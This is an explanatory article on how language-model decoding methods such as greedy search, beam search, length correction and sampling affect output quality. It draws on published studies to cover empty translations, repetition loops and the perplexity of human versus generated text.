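Karan and Du think the preference helps in reasoning, where a likely-looking step can lead to many improbable continuations and no good one. On a set of competition mathematics problems, one base model scored 49.6% with ordinary sampling, 69.0% at low temperature and 74.8% with an approximation to the power distribution at $\alpha = 4$. Researchers disagree about how closely that approximation follows the real distribution. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) reports that existing samplers do not reach the real distribution with a realistic amount of computation.

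The stock-reply problem also occurs in reasoning. In *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) studied systems that generate several solutions and take a majority vote on the answer. Sharpening the distribution over whole solutions before the vote lowered scores in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 18.5 percentage points. They attribute this to cases where a correct answer has several moderately probable solutions and a wrong answer has one very probable solution. The correct answer wins the vote under ordinary sampling, but after sharpening, the single wrong solution can become more probable than all the correct ones combined.

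### Whether generic text is predictable text

The case against local normalisation combines three claims: that the top-scoring text passes through low-entropy branches, that generic text is low-entropy, and that local normalisation is the cause. The derivation proves the first claim, provided that "low-entropy" means low min-entropy and the prefixes being compared are about equally probable. It applies to any probability distribution over texts, including one that matches human writing perfectly. We need data to establish which texts are generic, because the formula contains only probabilities.

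Wang and colleagues give the usual reasoning, that there are many more ways to be specific than to be generic. But they defined generic sentences as those with low perplexity under GPT-2, which assumes that generic text is probable instead of testing whether it is. The sentences they obtained, such as "What do you do for a living?", do look generic. Better evidence is that human raters in their experiments found beam-search replies much less specific than human ones. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) also observed in *Surface Form Competition* that language models often give a high probability to generic answers such as "I don't know".

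However, specific text can be predictable too. Few texts begin "Four score and seven years ago", but a model that has learned the Gettysburg Address can continue it almost word for word. Suppose the first six tokens have a total surprisal (negative log probability) of 40 bits and each later token adds 0.05 bits, while small talk adds 1 bit per token throughout. The speech becomes more probable than the small talk after about 42 tokens. At 100 tokens, the speech totals about 45 bits and the small talk 100, so a search for the most probable text of that length would rank the speech higher, even though it is not generic.

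Copying the input is another counterexample. Yoshida and colleagues point out that copying is a low-entropy behaviour because each input has only one exact copy. The copy is a bad reply because it adds nothing, but it is not generic, since it contains every detail of the input.

Probability can also be split among many generic replies. Sountsov and Sarawagi used "How are you?" as an example of an input with many correct replies, including "I am good" and "I am great", both of which are very generic.

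Holtzman and colleagues found the same competition between wordings in multiple-choice questions. Asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but gave "Canada" the higher probability when the correct option was written as "U.S. of A.". "Canada" is a more usual wording than "U.S. of A.", but no more generic. Maximising likelihood favours content whose probability is concentrated in one string. How often that content is also generic depends on the task and on how people write.

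### Whether local normalisation is the cause

The derivation does not use local normalisation, so the formula for the best completion also holds for a globally normalised model. If 1,000 replies are equally probable, none can have a probability above 1/1,000, whether the model divides by a total at every step or once at the end. Two models that represent the same distribution have the same mode, so global normalisation can help only if it produces a different distribution.

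Researchers have not settled whether the top-scoring text passes through predictable states, and they disagree about when it might. Andor and colleagues regard label bias as a limit on what a locally normalised model can express, but their theorem does not cover a chatbot that has the whole prompt. *An Empirical Investigation of Global and Local Normalization* (2019) instead says that label bias disappears under exact search, because locally and globally normalised models can then express the same distributions.

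That paper does describe how local normalisation can harm beam search. If a wrong prefix is in the beam, the probabilities of its successors must still sum to one, so the model cannot give all of them low scores at that step. A globally normalised model can give them all low scores, so it can more easily learn to drop the wrong prefix.

Imperfect training is another possible cause. Ou uses a small model trained on "Tom likes tea", "John likes tea" and "Alice like tea" to argue that label bias also causes problems in ordinary language models. Sountsov and Sarawagi trained local and global models on artificial sequences in which the best correct text always had a probability of 0.54 and a one-token wrong text 0.4. With no penalty on large parameter values, both models learned the same gap between the two texts. With a strong enough penalty, a common guard against overfitting, the local model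 ranked the wrong text first, although it still preferred the correct first token. Local normalisation contributes to the error in this case, since the correct text is the true mode. In the stock-reply example, the stock reply is the true mode, so a more accurate model of either kind would still prefer it.

Huang and colleagues' results also suggest that the quality of the model matters. Global normalisation raised accuracy from 75.63% to 76.32% on a small dataset of flight queries. On Spider, a larger set of database questions, accuracy was 73.79% with local normalisation and 73.69% with global. Huang and colleagues suspect that the stronger pretrained network they used for Spider had learned the step-by-step probabilities well enough to remove most of the label bias by itself. But they changed both the network and the dataset, so the comparison cannot show which one made the difference.

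## What beam width, length correction and exact search do to the output

A prefix with a nearly certain completion benefits only if the decoder keeps the prefix long enough to reach that completion. Narrow searches often drop it early, so a more thorough search can return worse text. *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation* (Murray and Chiang, 2018) illustrates this with a toy model that translates the French "un hélicoptère".

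### A wider beam on a two-word translation

The toy model works word by word, so it has to choose between "a" and "an" before the noun. It gives "a" a probability of 0.6 and "an" 0.4. Three of its nouns can follow "a", but only "autogyro", an older kind of rotor aircraft, can follow "an".

| First word | Second word | Probability of the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| a (0.6) | helicopter (0.6) | 0.36 |
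| a (0.6) | chopper (0.3) | 0.18 |
| a (0.6) | whirlybird (0.1) | 0.06 |
| an (0.4) | autogyro (1) | 0.40 |

Greedy search picks "a", then "helicopter", which gives the right translation, a phrase with a probability of 0.36 under the model. A beam of width 2 keeps both articles, compares all four phrases at the second step, and returns "an autogyro", which has a probability of 0.40. The wider beam avoids a search error, but its output is worse because the model's highest-scoring phrase is wrong.

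"A" has a surprisal of 0.74 bits and its best completion adds another 0.74, for a total of 1.47. "An" has a surprisal of 1.32 bits and its completion adds nothing, so its total is lower. Greedy search drops "an" because it compares only the first words. A beam wide enough to keep both words compares the totals and picks "an", which exposes the preference for predictable completions that pruning hides.

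Like a streaming speech recogniser, the toy model has to choose before it has all the relevant input, because it picks an article before it has the noun. A neural translation model reads the whole source sentence first, but Murray and Chiang argue that it can still overestimate the probability of a prefix. They argue that the probabilities of the completions cannot then correct the mistake, because they have to sum to one.

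Cohen and Beck (2019), in *Empirical Analysis of Beam Search Performance Degradation in Neural Sequence Models*, found a similar pattern in trained models on three generation tasks. As they widened the beam, the outputs increasingly contained very improbable tokens near the start, followed by much more probable ones. These outputs tended to get lower quality scores than less probable outputs without the pattern. When they barred the search from choosing tokens far less probable than the most probable one available, widening the beam no longer reduced quality.

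### Why translations become shorter

Nothing can follow the end token, so the min-entropy of the completion is zero, an extreme case of a predictable continuation. A finished text therefore keeps its probability, while every unfinished candidate loses some with each new token.

Murray and Chiang give the example of a sentence whose correct translation is "The British women won Olympic gold in pairs rowing". Their model assigned the empty translation, which is just the end token, a log-probability of −10.1, or a probability of about 1 in 24,000. The end token ranked 622nd among the possible first tokens, so a beam of ordinary width would drop the empty translation immediately. But by the third step the correct translation already scored lower than the empty one, and its score could only fall further. A beam of 1,000 would keep the empty translation and rank it above the correct one.

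An empty output with a probability of 1 in 24,000 has a log-probability of −10.1. A translation of twenty tokens, each with a probability of 0.6, scores lower, at −10.2. The empty output is the simplest example of a low-entropy distractor. There is only one way to write nothing, so it gets all the probability that the model assigns to stopping immediately.

Murray and Chiang measured the effect on a Russian–English system trained on about a million sentences. BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 based on how many short word sequences it shares with a human translation. The figures in brackets are the output's length relative to the human translation.

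| Score that the beam maximises | Width 10 | Width 100 | Width 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of log-probabilities | 24.9 (0.90) | 23.3 (0.84) | 3.7 (0.31) |
| Sum plus a word reward | 26.5 (0.98) | 26.5 (0.98) | 25.7 (1.02) |
| Average log-probability | 26.2 (0.96) | 26.3 (0.96) | 25.3 (1.02) |

At a beam width of 1,000, the system without length correction returned an empty translation for 37.3% of the sentences. It still did well on short sentences, whose correct translations lose less probability before they end.

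Murray and Chiang expected a wider beam to do more harm to weaker models with less training data, but their results do not clearly support this. Widening the beam from 10 to 50 lowered BLEU by 1.0 for German–English, their largest training set, and by 1.1 for both Russian–English and a small French–English set. On the same small set in the other direction, BLEU rose by 0.3.

The word reward in the second row adds a constant $\gamma$ for each token in a text $y$ of length $|y|$:

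$$s(y) = \log p(y) + \gamma \, |y|$$

Murray and Chiang chose $\gamma$ by raising it when the system's translations were shorter than the human ones and lowering it when they were longer. At beam width 1,000, this gave $\gamma = 0.562$. With that reward, any token with a probability above 0.57 raises the score instead of lowering it. The score of the twenty-token translation in the earlier example rises from −10.2 to about +1.0, well above that of the empty translation.

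Murray and Chiang describe a model with a length reward as no longer locally normalised, since the adjusted scores of the next tokens do not correspond to probabilities that sum to one. They argue that local normalisation is the root of the problem and that the reward is a minimal, globally normalised fix with a single parameter. In their experiment, correcting the length recovers nearly all the BLEU lost with wide beams, so short output explains most of the damage. But the experiment cannot establish that local normalisation made the output short, because they kept the underlying network fixed and tuned only the reward.

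### Searching without errors

Even a beam of 1,000 can miss the most probable translation. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) used exact search to find the most probable translation of all 2,169 sentences in an English–German test set. The table gives the percentage of sentences with a search error and the percentage with an empty translation.

| Search | BLEU | Search errors | Empty translations |
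|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam, width 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

Beam search produced good translations even though it missed the mode, the model's most probable translation, for more than half of the sentences. Widening the beam to 100 made decoding ten times slower, and the search still missed the mode for 53.6% of sentences. For nearly all source sentences longer than 40 tokens, the most probable translation was empty.

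Stahlberg and Byrne then tried to correct the length. When they required translations to be more than a quarter as long as the source, many of the most probable ones were still only 0.3 to 0.5 times as long. When they fixed the length to that of the human translation, exact search scored 37.9 BLEU, compared with 37.0 for ordinary beam search on the same sentences. The most probable translation of the right length was about as good as beam search's output, so in this task the preference for predictable text lowered quality mainly by making translations too short.

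Length normalisation also recovered most of the lost BLEU, raising exact search's score on those sentences from 27.2 to 36.4, 0.6 points below the best beam search. Stahlberg and Byrne conclude that it does not fix the underlying fault in the model.

These results describe translation systems from 2018 and may not hold for current ones. Even then, with a larger and more heavily tuned system, the most likely output was empty for 25.8% of the sentences, about half the rate of the smaller one. Researchers have since applied exact search to general-purpose language models, as Yoshida and colleagues did with Meta's LLaMA.

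No method is likely to make exact search fast for every model. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (Pachet and Roy, 2026) proves that finding the most probable text is NP-hard, so a fast general method would also quickly solve a large class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. The proof uses satisfiability, the problem of finding true-or-false values for the variables in a logical formula that make the formula true.

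One can build a language model for any Boolean formula as follows. The model first writes $m$ random bits, one for each variable, so every combination has probability $2^{-m}$. If the bits make the formula true, the model ends the text with probability 1. Otherwise, it writes one of two extra symbols, each with probability 1/2, and then ends the text. A text that satisfies the formula therefore has probability $2^{-m}$, and any other text the model can produce has half that. If the formula has a solution, the most probable text contains one.

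In this model, the mode is a prefix whose completion is certain, and the prefix's probability doesn't help the search find it. With 20 variables there are about a million equally probable prefixes. If only one satisfies the formula, a beam of width 10 has a roughly 1 in 100,000 chance of keeping it. However, the proof concerns the worst case, so it is compatible with Stahlberg and Byrne's success on a whole test set.

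### Why small beams work

If the most probable translation is so often empty, beam search must owe its success to something other than finding it. Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020), in *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?*, looked for an objective that beam search solves exactly. For greedy search, they found that the objective is

$$\log p(y) - \lambda \sum_t \left( u_t(y_t) - \min_v u_t(v) \right)^2$$

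Here $u_t$ is the surprisal of a token at step $t$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty at each step grows with the square of the difference between the chosen token's surprisal and the lowest surprisal at that step, so it is zero for the most probable token. With $\lambda = 0$ the best text is the mode, and as $\lambda$ grows without limit the best text becomes the output of greedy search. Beam search of width $k$ solves a similar objective for sets of $k$ texts.

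The penalty makes decoding less likely to choose a text in which one very improbable token is followed by easily predicted ones. Meister and colleagues connect this to the uniform information density hypothesis from cognitive science, which holds that speakers who can word a message in several ways tend to choose the wording that spreads information more evenly. In "How big is the family that you cook for?", the word "that" is optional. Without it, "you" carries more information, because it both marks the start of a new clause and supplies part of its content.

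The empty translation's surprisal is very uneven because it all falls on one token. A simpler penalty that Meister and colleagues tested adds up the squares of the surprisals. In the British rowers example, the empty translation gets a penalty of 10.1², or 102. The twenty-token translation with a probability of 0.6 at each step has almost the same total surprisal, but a penalty of only 5.2. A $\lambda$ of about 0.001 is enough to rank the twenty-token translation first.

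On English–French translation, the BLEU score of ordinary beam search fell from 36.42 at width 5 to 14.66 at width 500. Penalties on uneven surprisal kept the scores at width 500 around 36. Exact search with the greedy penalty scored close to the best beam search result.

The evidence that evenness itself is responsible is weaker. The two penalties that measure evenness most directly, the variance of the surprisals and the difference between neighbouring surprisals, worked worst. Meister and colleagues suggest this may be because neither penalises high surprisal. Avoiding very improbable tokens may therefore matter more than evenness, which would agree with Cohen and Beck's result.

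The hypothesis also applies only to wordings with the same content. Candidate translations roughly meet this condition because the source sentence determines what to say. In open-ended generation the content can vary, and a text can have perfectly even surprisal because it repeats the same sentence forever.

### How length correction favours loops

Suppose a text opens with 20 tokens that have a total surprisal of 60 bits, or 3 bits each. It then repeats one of its sentences, and each repeated token adds 0.05 bits. After $n$ repeated tokens, the average surprisal is

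$$\frac{60 + 0.05\,n}{20 + n}$$

| Repeated tokens | Total surprisal (bits) | Average per token (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 3.00 |
| 20 | 61 | 1.53 |
| 180 | 69 | 0.35 |
| 980 | 109 | 0.11 |

A repeating text gets its best summed log-probability by stopping early, but its average improves with every repetition. A text that keeps introducing new material at 3 bits per token stays at an average of 3 bits. If the repeated tokens also become more predictable as the loop continues, the average log-probability rises towards zero, its maximum. The highest-scoring text may then be the longest one the length limit allows, and without a limit there may be no highest-scoring text.

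A word reward has the same weakness. Murray and Chiang's value of 0.562 corresponds to 0.81 bits, so each repeated token would raise the score by a net 0.76 bits. Translation mostly avoids this problem because a model that has translated the whole source sentence normally gives the end token a high probability. Stahlberg and Byrne's normalised search also considered only a limited range of lengths, such as up to 1.2 times the length of the source. Stories and articles have no such natural limit on length. When a decoder compares texts of equal length, summing and averaging the log-probabilities produce the same ranking, so a repetitive loop can score highest even without length correction.

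Both failures can occur with the same prompt. Holtzman and colleagues gave GPT-2 the opening of a news story about unicorns in the Andes. At a beam width of 32, the model began to describe a scientific study and then repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. At widths of 64 and above, it stopped immediately after the prompt.

They also found that GPT-2 gave a phrase a higher probability each time the context repeated it. This held for the vast majority of phrases they tried, whatever the length, and even for phrases picked at random. The rise can be correct, since a document that has already repeated a line ten times, such as a song or a log file, may well repeat it again. But it can also lead a search for probable text towards repetition, because the first few repetitions make all the later ones more probable.

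Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, found that 43% of n-grams (short runs of consecutive tokens) in their model's greedy continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. They also had the model predict each next token in human-written passages. Its most probable token had already appeared in the preceding 128 words 62% of the time, compared with 49% for the token the human writer used. The model's top choices included 11,600 different tokens, compared with 18,900 in the human text.

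Welleck and colleagues blame likelihood training, arguing that it gives too much probability to repeated and frequent words. The next-token figures do not prove this, because they compare the model's top choice with the word a person wrote. Even a perfect model's top choice would often be a common or recently used word, since each rare alternative is less likely.

### Loops in newer models

GPT-2 and the model from Welleck and colleagues both date from 2019, and later chat models looped much less. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found little looping in several models trained to follow instructions. But looping returned with reasoning models, and *Circular Reasoning* (2026) describes this as a re-emergence of the older problem.

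Pipis and colleagues gave nine open reasoning models problems from a US high-school mathematics competition. They counted an output as looping if it contained the same 30-token sequence at least 20 times. All nine models looped at low temperature, and smaller models looped more. Within one family, a model with 1.5 billion parameters looped 76% of the time and one with 32 billion looped 37% of the time. Under greedy search, a small model trained to imitate a larger one looped on 30% of its responses, compared with 4% for the larger model.

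If the small model had learned the larger one's distribution perfectly, it would loop no more often than the larger one, so Pipis and colleagues attribute much of the looping to errors in learning. In one case, they had the larger model continue the small model's text with greedy search from just before a loop began, and it made progress without looping. Greedy search alone was therefore not enough to produce that loop.

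They explain the effect with almost the same calculation as for the stock reply. Suppose a model can either go back and restate something, with probability $p$, or take the one correct next step, which it cannot distinguish from $n - 1$ wrong ones. The model spreads the remaining $1 - p$ evenly over the $n$ steps, giving each $(1 - p)/n$. Greedy search then goes back whenever $p$ exceeds $1/(n + 1)$, and may do so again the next time it reaches the same point.

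To test this, Pipis and colleagues trained small models to find a path through a graph in which several branches lead out from a centre. In the training examples, the path took the correct branch 70% of the time and returned to the start 30% of the time. A model that cannot tell five branches apart gives each one a probability of 0.14 and the return 0.30, so greedy search keeps returning to the start. The trained models did loop heavily at low temperature. A better model could give the one correct branch the full 0.7, whereas it would still divide its probability among the thousand specific replies in the earlier example, because all of them were good.

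Raising the temperature largely removed the loops in real reasoning models, although the small models still wrote longer answers than the larger one.

Once a repetition loop has begun, it can become almost impossible to leave. In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) repeated sentences up to 200 times in the context of eleven open chat and reasoning models and measured the probability that the repetition would continue. This probability rose steeply over the first few repetitions and then, in most models, kept rising slowly. After 200 repetitions, the median log-odds of the next repeated token ranged from 6 in one Llama model to 18 in one of Google's Gemma models. Log-odds of 6 correspond to a probability of 0.9975. If every token of a ten-token sentence had that probability, ordinary sampling would repeat the sentence about 40 more times on average. With log-odds of 18,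 the average would be more than six million.

*FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) reports similar behaviour in pruned models, which have had some parameters removed to save computation. In its example, the probabilities of the repeated tokens quickly approach 1.

Sampling from the full distribution always leaves a small chance of escaping a repetition loop, but truncating the distribution can remove it. Nucleus sampling with $p = 0.9$ leaves only one candidate when that token has a probability of at least 0.9. In Chen and Wang's tests, half of the sentences had reached that level on every token after 5 to 71 repetitions, depending on the model. Greedy search stays in the loop as long as the repeated token is the most probable one, even if its probability is below 0.9.

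How often loops begin depends on the task. With the developers' recommended settings, Chen and Wang found loops in none of Qwen3-4B's prose and 7% of Llama 3.1 8B's. For structured output such as tables, lists and data files, the rates were 21% and 16%. Structured text has a repeating format, which may make models more likely to repeat the content too.

Text can fall into loops even when the next token is not nearly certain at every step. In *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation*, Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2026) adjusted the temperature during generation to hold the entropy of the next token constant. Text still collapsed into loops when they held the entropy below a critical level. At an ordinary fixed temperature of 0.7, only 8% of runs avoided collapse, though they also count a gradual loss of variety as collapse.

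Larger and more recent models can also loop without any search for the most probable text. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) sampled from sixteen models of up to 671 billion parameters, using temperature 1 and nucleus sampling with $p = 0.9$. The prompts were short, neutral openings such as "Actually," without the usual chat formatting. Overall, 6.8% of the outputs fell into repetition, ranging from 1.9% for DeepSeek models to 10.3% for Qwen models. More than 96% of these loops continued until the length limit.

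Some of the repeated text was generic. Four stock expressions, including "let me know" and "best regards", appeared in 27.8% of the Qwen outputs with loops. But the loops from Llama models included links to individuals' social-media accounts, and one from DeepSeek contained a complete mathematics question with its solution. Repetition makes any text predictable, even if it isn't generic.

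## The measured perplexity of human and generated text

To test whether generated text is generally more predictable than human writing, researchers score many texts of each kind with the same language model and compare the average scores. Looping outputs are not enough to answer this question.

### GPT-2 on web pages

Holtzman and colleagues prompted GPT-2 Large with the first paragraphs of web documents it had not trained on, each cut to at most 40 tokens. They produced 5,000 continuations with each decoder. A continuation stopped at the end token or after 200 tokens. GPT-2 Large then scored both the continuations and the human text. The last column of the table gives the share of texts that ended in a loop, meaning a phrase of two or more tokens that occurred at least three times at the end. "Pure sampling" is ancestral sampling from the full distribution.

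| Text | Perplexity | Bits per token | Ends in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 12.38 | 3.63 | 0.28% |
| Greedy search | 1.50 | 0.58 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, width 16 | 1.48 | 0.57 | 28.94% |
| Top-k, k = 40, temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 1.80 | 8.86% |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 6.88 | 2.78 | 0.78% |
| Temperature 0.9 | 10.25 | 3.36 | 0.66% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 3.71 | 0.36% |
| Pure sampling | 22.73 | 4.51 | 0.22% |

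Over 200 tokens, the human text would have a total surprisal of about 726 bits and the beam-search text about 113. As with the whale story, search errors cannot explain this gap, since a perfect search would only widen it. The gap also does not prove that GPT-2's probabilities are wrong, because the most probable text has a lower surprisal than the average text under any model, however accurate.

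Pure sampling provides a better test of the model. Let $h$ be the distribution of human text and $q$ the model's distribution. The average surprisal of human text under the model is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim h}[-\log q(x)] = H(h) + D(h \,\|\, q)$$

Here $H(h)$ is the entropy of human text. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra surprisal from using the model's probabilities instead of the true ones. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions match. If GPT-2 matched human writing exactly, human text and pure samples would have the same average surprisal. They differ by 0.88 bits per token, so GPT-2 has a model error. Its pure samples are more surprising than human text, while beam search output is less surprising.

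Because the divergence in the formula cannot be negative, human text has an entropy of at most 3.63 bits per token in this setting, compared with about 4.51 for GPT-2's own distribution. The model spreads its probability too widely, and sampling compounds the error because later tokens depend on earlier mistakes.

Most of the other decoders overcorrect this excess, producing text with lower perplexity than human writing. Nucleus sampling comes closest to the human figure. Top-k sampling with $k$ = 40 produces text with only a little over half the perplexity of human text, yet fewer than 1% of its outputs end in a loop. Text can therefore be much more predictable than human writing without obvious repetition. Greedy and beam search have almost the same perplexity, but beam search has a much lower loop rate. That rate may understate how repetitive beam search is, since Holtzman and colleagues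 found that wider beams looped less largely because they produced shorter texts.

They also argue that a good decoder should match the perplexity of human text. To check this, they trained a classifier to separate human from generated text using the model's probability and 20 people's ratings of how typical each text seemed. On the resulting scale, where higher means harder to separate, nucleus sampling scored 0.97, pure sampling 0.67 and top-k sampling ($k$ = 40) 0.19. Because the classifier uses the model's probability, unusually predictable text scores lower even when people like it, so these results are not independent support for matching perplexity.

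### The conjecture from Grice

Holtzman and colleagues suggest that people don't write the most probable text because they avoid stating the obvious. They infer this from the work of the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued in 1975 that speakers follow shared maxims, such as giving as much information as the exchange requires. They conjecture that this tendency is an intrinsic property of human language. In their view, a model that assigns probabilities one word at a time will have trouble capturing it, and larger models trained in the same way are unlikely to solve the problem.

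The first of the conjecture's two claims is that human text is less predictable than it could be because people avoid the obvious. The perplexity table cannot support this explanation over any other, because any source with some variety produces texts less probable than its most probable one. Even a biased coin, which has no communicative aim, usually produces long sequences less probable than the one in which every toss lands on the likelier side.

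Contrary to the second claim, nothing in the chain rule prevents word-by-word models from learning to avoid obvious statements. If people rarely make such statements, they are rare in the training text, and training lowers their probability.

One way to test the second claim is to compare, in human-written passages, the model's entropy for each next token with the surprisal of the token the writer chose. If writers avoid the obvious more than the model predicts, the average surprisal should exceed the average entropy. The existing evidence does not show this. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) cites a 2020 study by Braverman and colleagues in which the model's entropy matched the surprisal of human text at the start of a generated passage and then rose above it. Writers could still avoid the obvious at particular points, such as by leaving out a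 fact the reader already knows, without this being visible in an average over all tokens.

A more direct experiment would vary what the reader knows. Researchers could ask people to describe the same event to readers who know a certain fact and to readers who don't, and count how often the writers mention the fact. They could then give a model the same information about the reader and check whether its probabilities shift by as much.

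Such an experiment would also need a measure of what is obvious to a person, because surprisal under a model is a poor substitute. *Glitter* (Černý, Kvapilíková and Cinková, 2026), a paper on administrative documents, points out that some texts are highly predictable to language models but incomprehensible to human readers.

### How quality changes with likelihood

Perplexity measures how probable human text is under a model, but not what readers prefer. In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020), Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues asked 146 crowdworkers to rate continuations by a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality". Each prompt was the first 20 words of a text from GPT-2's test set, and each continuation had exactly 30 tokens.

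Ratings rose with the model's log-probability up to about −58 and then fell, a pattern Zhang and colleagues call the likelihood trap. For 30 tokens, −58 corresponds to a perplexity of about 6.9. One of their prompts was a complaint about a company's phone menu that ended "but you can still get a live". The table converts the log-probabilities of three continuations into perplexities.

| Continuation | Log-probability | Perplexity |
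|---|---|---|
| Repeats the prompt | −23 | 2.2 |
| Carries on the complaint sensibly | −86 | 18 |
| Strings together names and fragments | −229 | about 2,100 |

Fewer than 0.5% of the model's samples had a probability above the turning point. Sampling therefore almost never reaches the falling part of the curve, but searching for the most probable text leads directly to it.

The turning point is less precise than it looks. The curve is based on 100 sentences, averaged in groups of five. The turning point also varies with the prompt. When Zhang and colleagues used −58.09 as a fixed limit for every prompt, it excluded nearly half of the samples for some prompts and almost none for others. In a separate check, the raters agreed only modestly on which of two continuations was better, scoring 0.20 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

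A perplexity of 6.9 is also well below the 12.38 that Holtzman and colleagues measured for human text with nearly the same model. The curve describes GPT-2's output, and a surprising token from GPT-2 is more likely to be a mistake than one from a human writer. Higher probability may have helped partly by reducing mistakes, so the lower perplexity doesn't necessarily mean that readers want text more predictable than what people write.

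Zhang and colleagues found more direct evidence that total probability does not determine quality. They paired samples drawn at temperature 0.7 with pure samples of the same total log-probability, and raters clearly preferred the temperature-0.7 samples. This may be because a pure sample can reach a given total with one very improbable token among very predictable ones, which low-temperature sampling makes less likely, but they did not test this explanation.

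### Text near the model's entropy

In *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) proposed that this curve has its shape because text seems human when its surprisal is close to the entropy of natural language. Text with much lower surprisal carries too little information and seems dull, while text with much higher surprisal is hard to process.

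Meister and colleagues tested this on two English tasks. For stories, they trained GPT-2 Medium further on WritingPrompts, a collection of prompts and stories from Reddit. For summaries, they used BART, a model that reads a whole article before writing, trained on news. They generated text with greedy search, three kinds of beam search, three kinds of sampling and a method that picks the sample most similar to the others. Five people rated each of 200 examples per decoder and task on two scales from 0 to 7. To estimate the entropy for each prompt, they averaged the surprisal of 100 pure samples.

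Human stories and the best-rated generated stories had surprisal close to the model's entropy, while the worst-rated generated stories had much lower surprisal. Raters ranked the human story first in 47% of cases and tied for first in another 16%. Texts within one standard deviation of the entropy had a higher average rating than those outside it (p < 0.001). Meister and colleagues plot this difference but give no figure for its size, so the test shows that the effect exists but gives little indication of how much it matters.

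The evidence mainly covers one side of the hypothesis. Nearly all the decoders favour probable text, so fewer than 5% of the rated texts were more surprising than the interval's upper limit. The ratings therefore compare texts near the entropy with texts that are too predictable, many of them presumably from greedy and beam search. The predictable texts may have scored badly because they repeated themselves, regardless of their information content.

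The result for human text is better evidence about the model than about readers. If a model matches human writing, the average surprisal of human text equals the model's own entropy, by the formula above with $h = q$. GPT-2 Medium had trained further on the same kind of stories, which would have brought it closer to this match than GPT-2 Large was on general web text. The interval is also wide, since about 68% of a model's own samples fall within one standard deviation of the average if surprisal follows a bell curve.

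### Newer base and tuned models

GPT-2's excess surprise under pure sampling persists in much larger models. Cao and colleagues tested four families of base models with up to 72 billion parameters, including Qwen2.5 and Llama 3. Each model was given 128 tokens of a Wikipedia article, a story or a solution to a programming problem, and continued it by pure sampling for up to 1,024 tokens. The researchers generated 5,000 continuations for each combination of model and dataset, and scored each one with the model that had produced it.

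The surprisal of the human text stayed level or fell slightly from one token to the next, while the surprisal of the generated text started close to it and kept rising. Cao and colleagues estimate that making a model ten times as large shrinks the gap between the two by only about 11% for articles and stories, but by about 50% for code. They attribute this difference to rare words and ideas, which are more common in prose. Even when a larger model is trained on more data, many things still appear only once in the training data, and the model's text may go wrong after it samples one of them.

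Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, lowered the entropy of the output and raised the surprisal of human text in most of the tuned models. The largest tuned models ended up with too little entropy rather than too much. Tuning made the mismatch worse in Llama 3, but Cao and colleagues suspect that they set up its tokenizer incorrectly.

They also looked at individual outputs of Qwen2.5-14B, a base model. Passages with a perplexity of about 13 read like ordinary encyclopaedia prose, and passages above about 130 were incoherent. The most predictable passages were either repetitive, such as a numbered list of tropical storms, or copies of training text. One passage, with a perplexity of 1.07, described an episode of the television series *The Office*, including its writer, director and broadcast date. The model had memorised this passage, so its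 perplexity was low even though the text was not at all generic.

Most comparisons that use a separate scoring model find current chatbots' text more predictable than human text, but the gap is much smaller than it was for beam search in 2019. In *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing*, Cekini, Biondi and colleagues (2026) prompted OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra to rewrite 496 Reuters news articles of about 500 words each, keeping the facts but changing the words. They used OpenAI's own decoder. Under OPT-125M, a small model from Meta, the average surprisal per token was 2.95 for the originals and 2.76 for the rewrites. If those figures use natural logarithms, the perplexities are about 19 and 16.

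The rewrites had lower perplexity even though they used longer and rarer words. They also repeated words less, scoring 32% higher on average for lexical diversity. Text can have low perplexity without plain wording because a rare word can still be predictable in context, as "electorate" is after a paragraph about voting.

In a second experiment on rewriting, *Please Make it Sound like Human* (2026) compares models trained to turn AI-written text into more human-like prose. Under GPT-2, the human reference texts had a perplexity of 23.69, compared with 9.03 for rewrites by Mistral-7B. But rewrites by two versions of BART had perplexities of 26.69 and 27.15, slightly above the human level. BART and Mistral-7B both normalise locally, so local normalisation alone does not make a model's output more predictable than human text.

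Detectors of machine-written text depend on the same difference. The simplest one computes a text's average log-probability and flags the text as machine-written if the value is high. *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Text via Implicit Reward Model* (2026) includes this method as a baseline, with Google's small Gemma-2-2B chat model as the scorer. When the machine-written text was unedited, it scored higher than the human text in about 95% of random pairs. This fell to 71% after paraphrasing and to 60% after small changes, while guessing would give 50%.

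Variation in surprisal within a text can also help detect generated text. *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025) finds that surprisal is lower and varies less from token to token in GPT-4-Turbo essays than in human ones, and attributes this to models being optimised for likelihood. Cao and colleagues' results suggest otherwise, because base models trained only for likelihood produce text that is too surprising when sampled without restrictions. Tuning and truncated or low-temperature sampling are more plausible causes.

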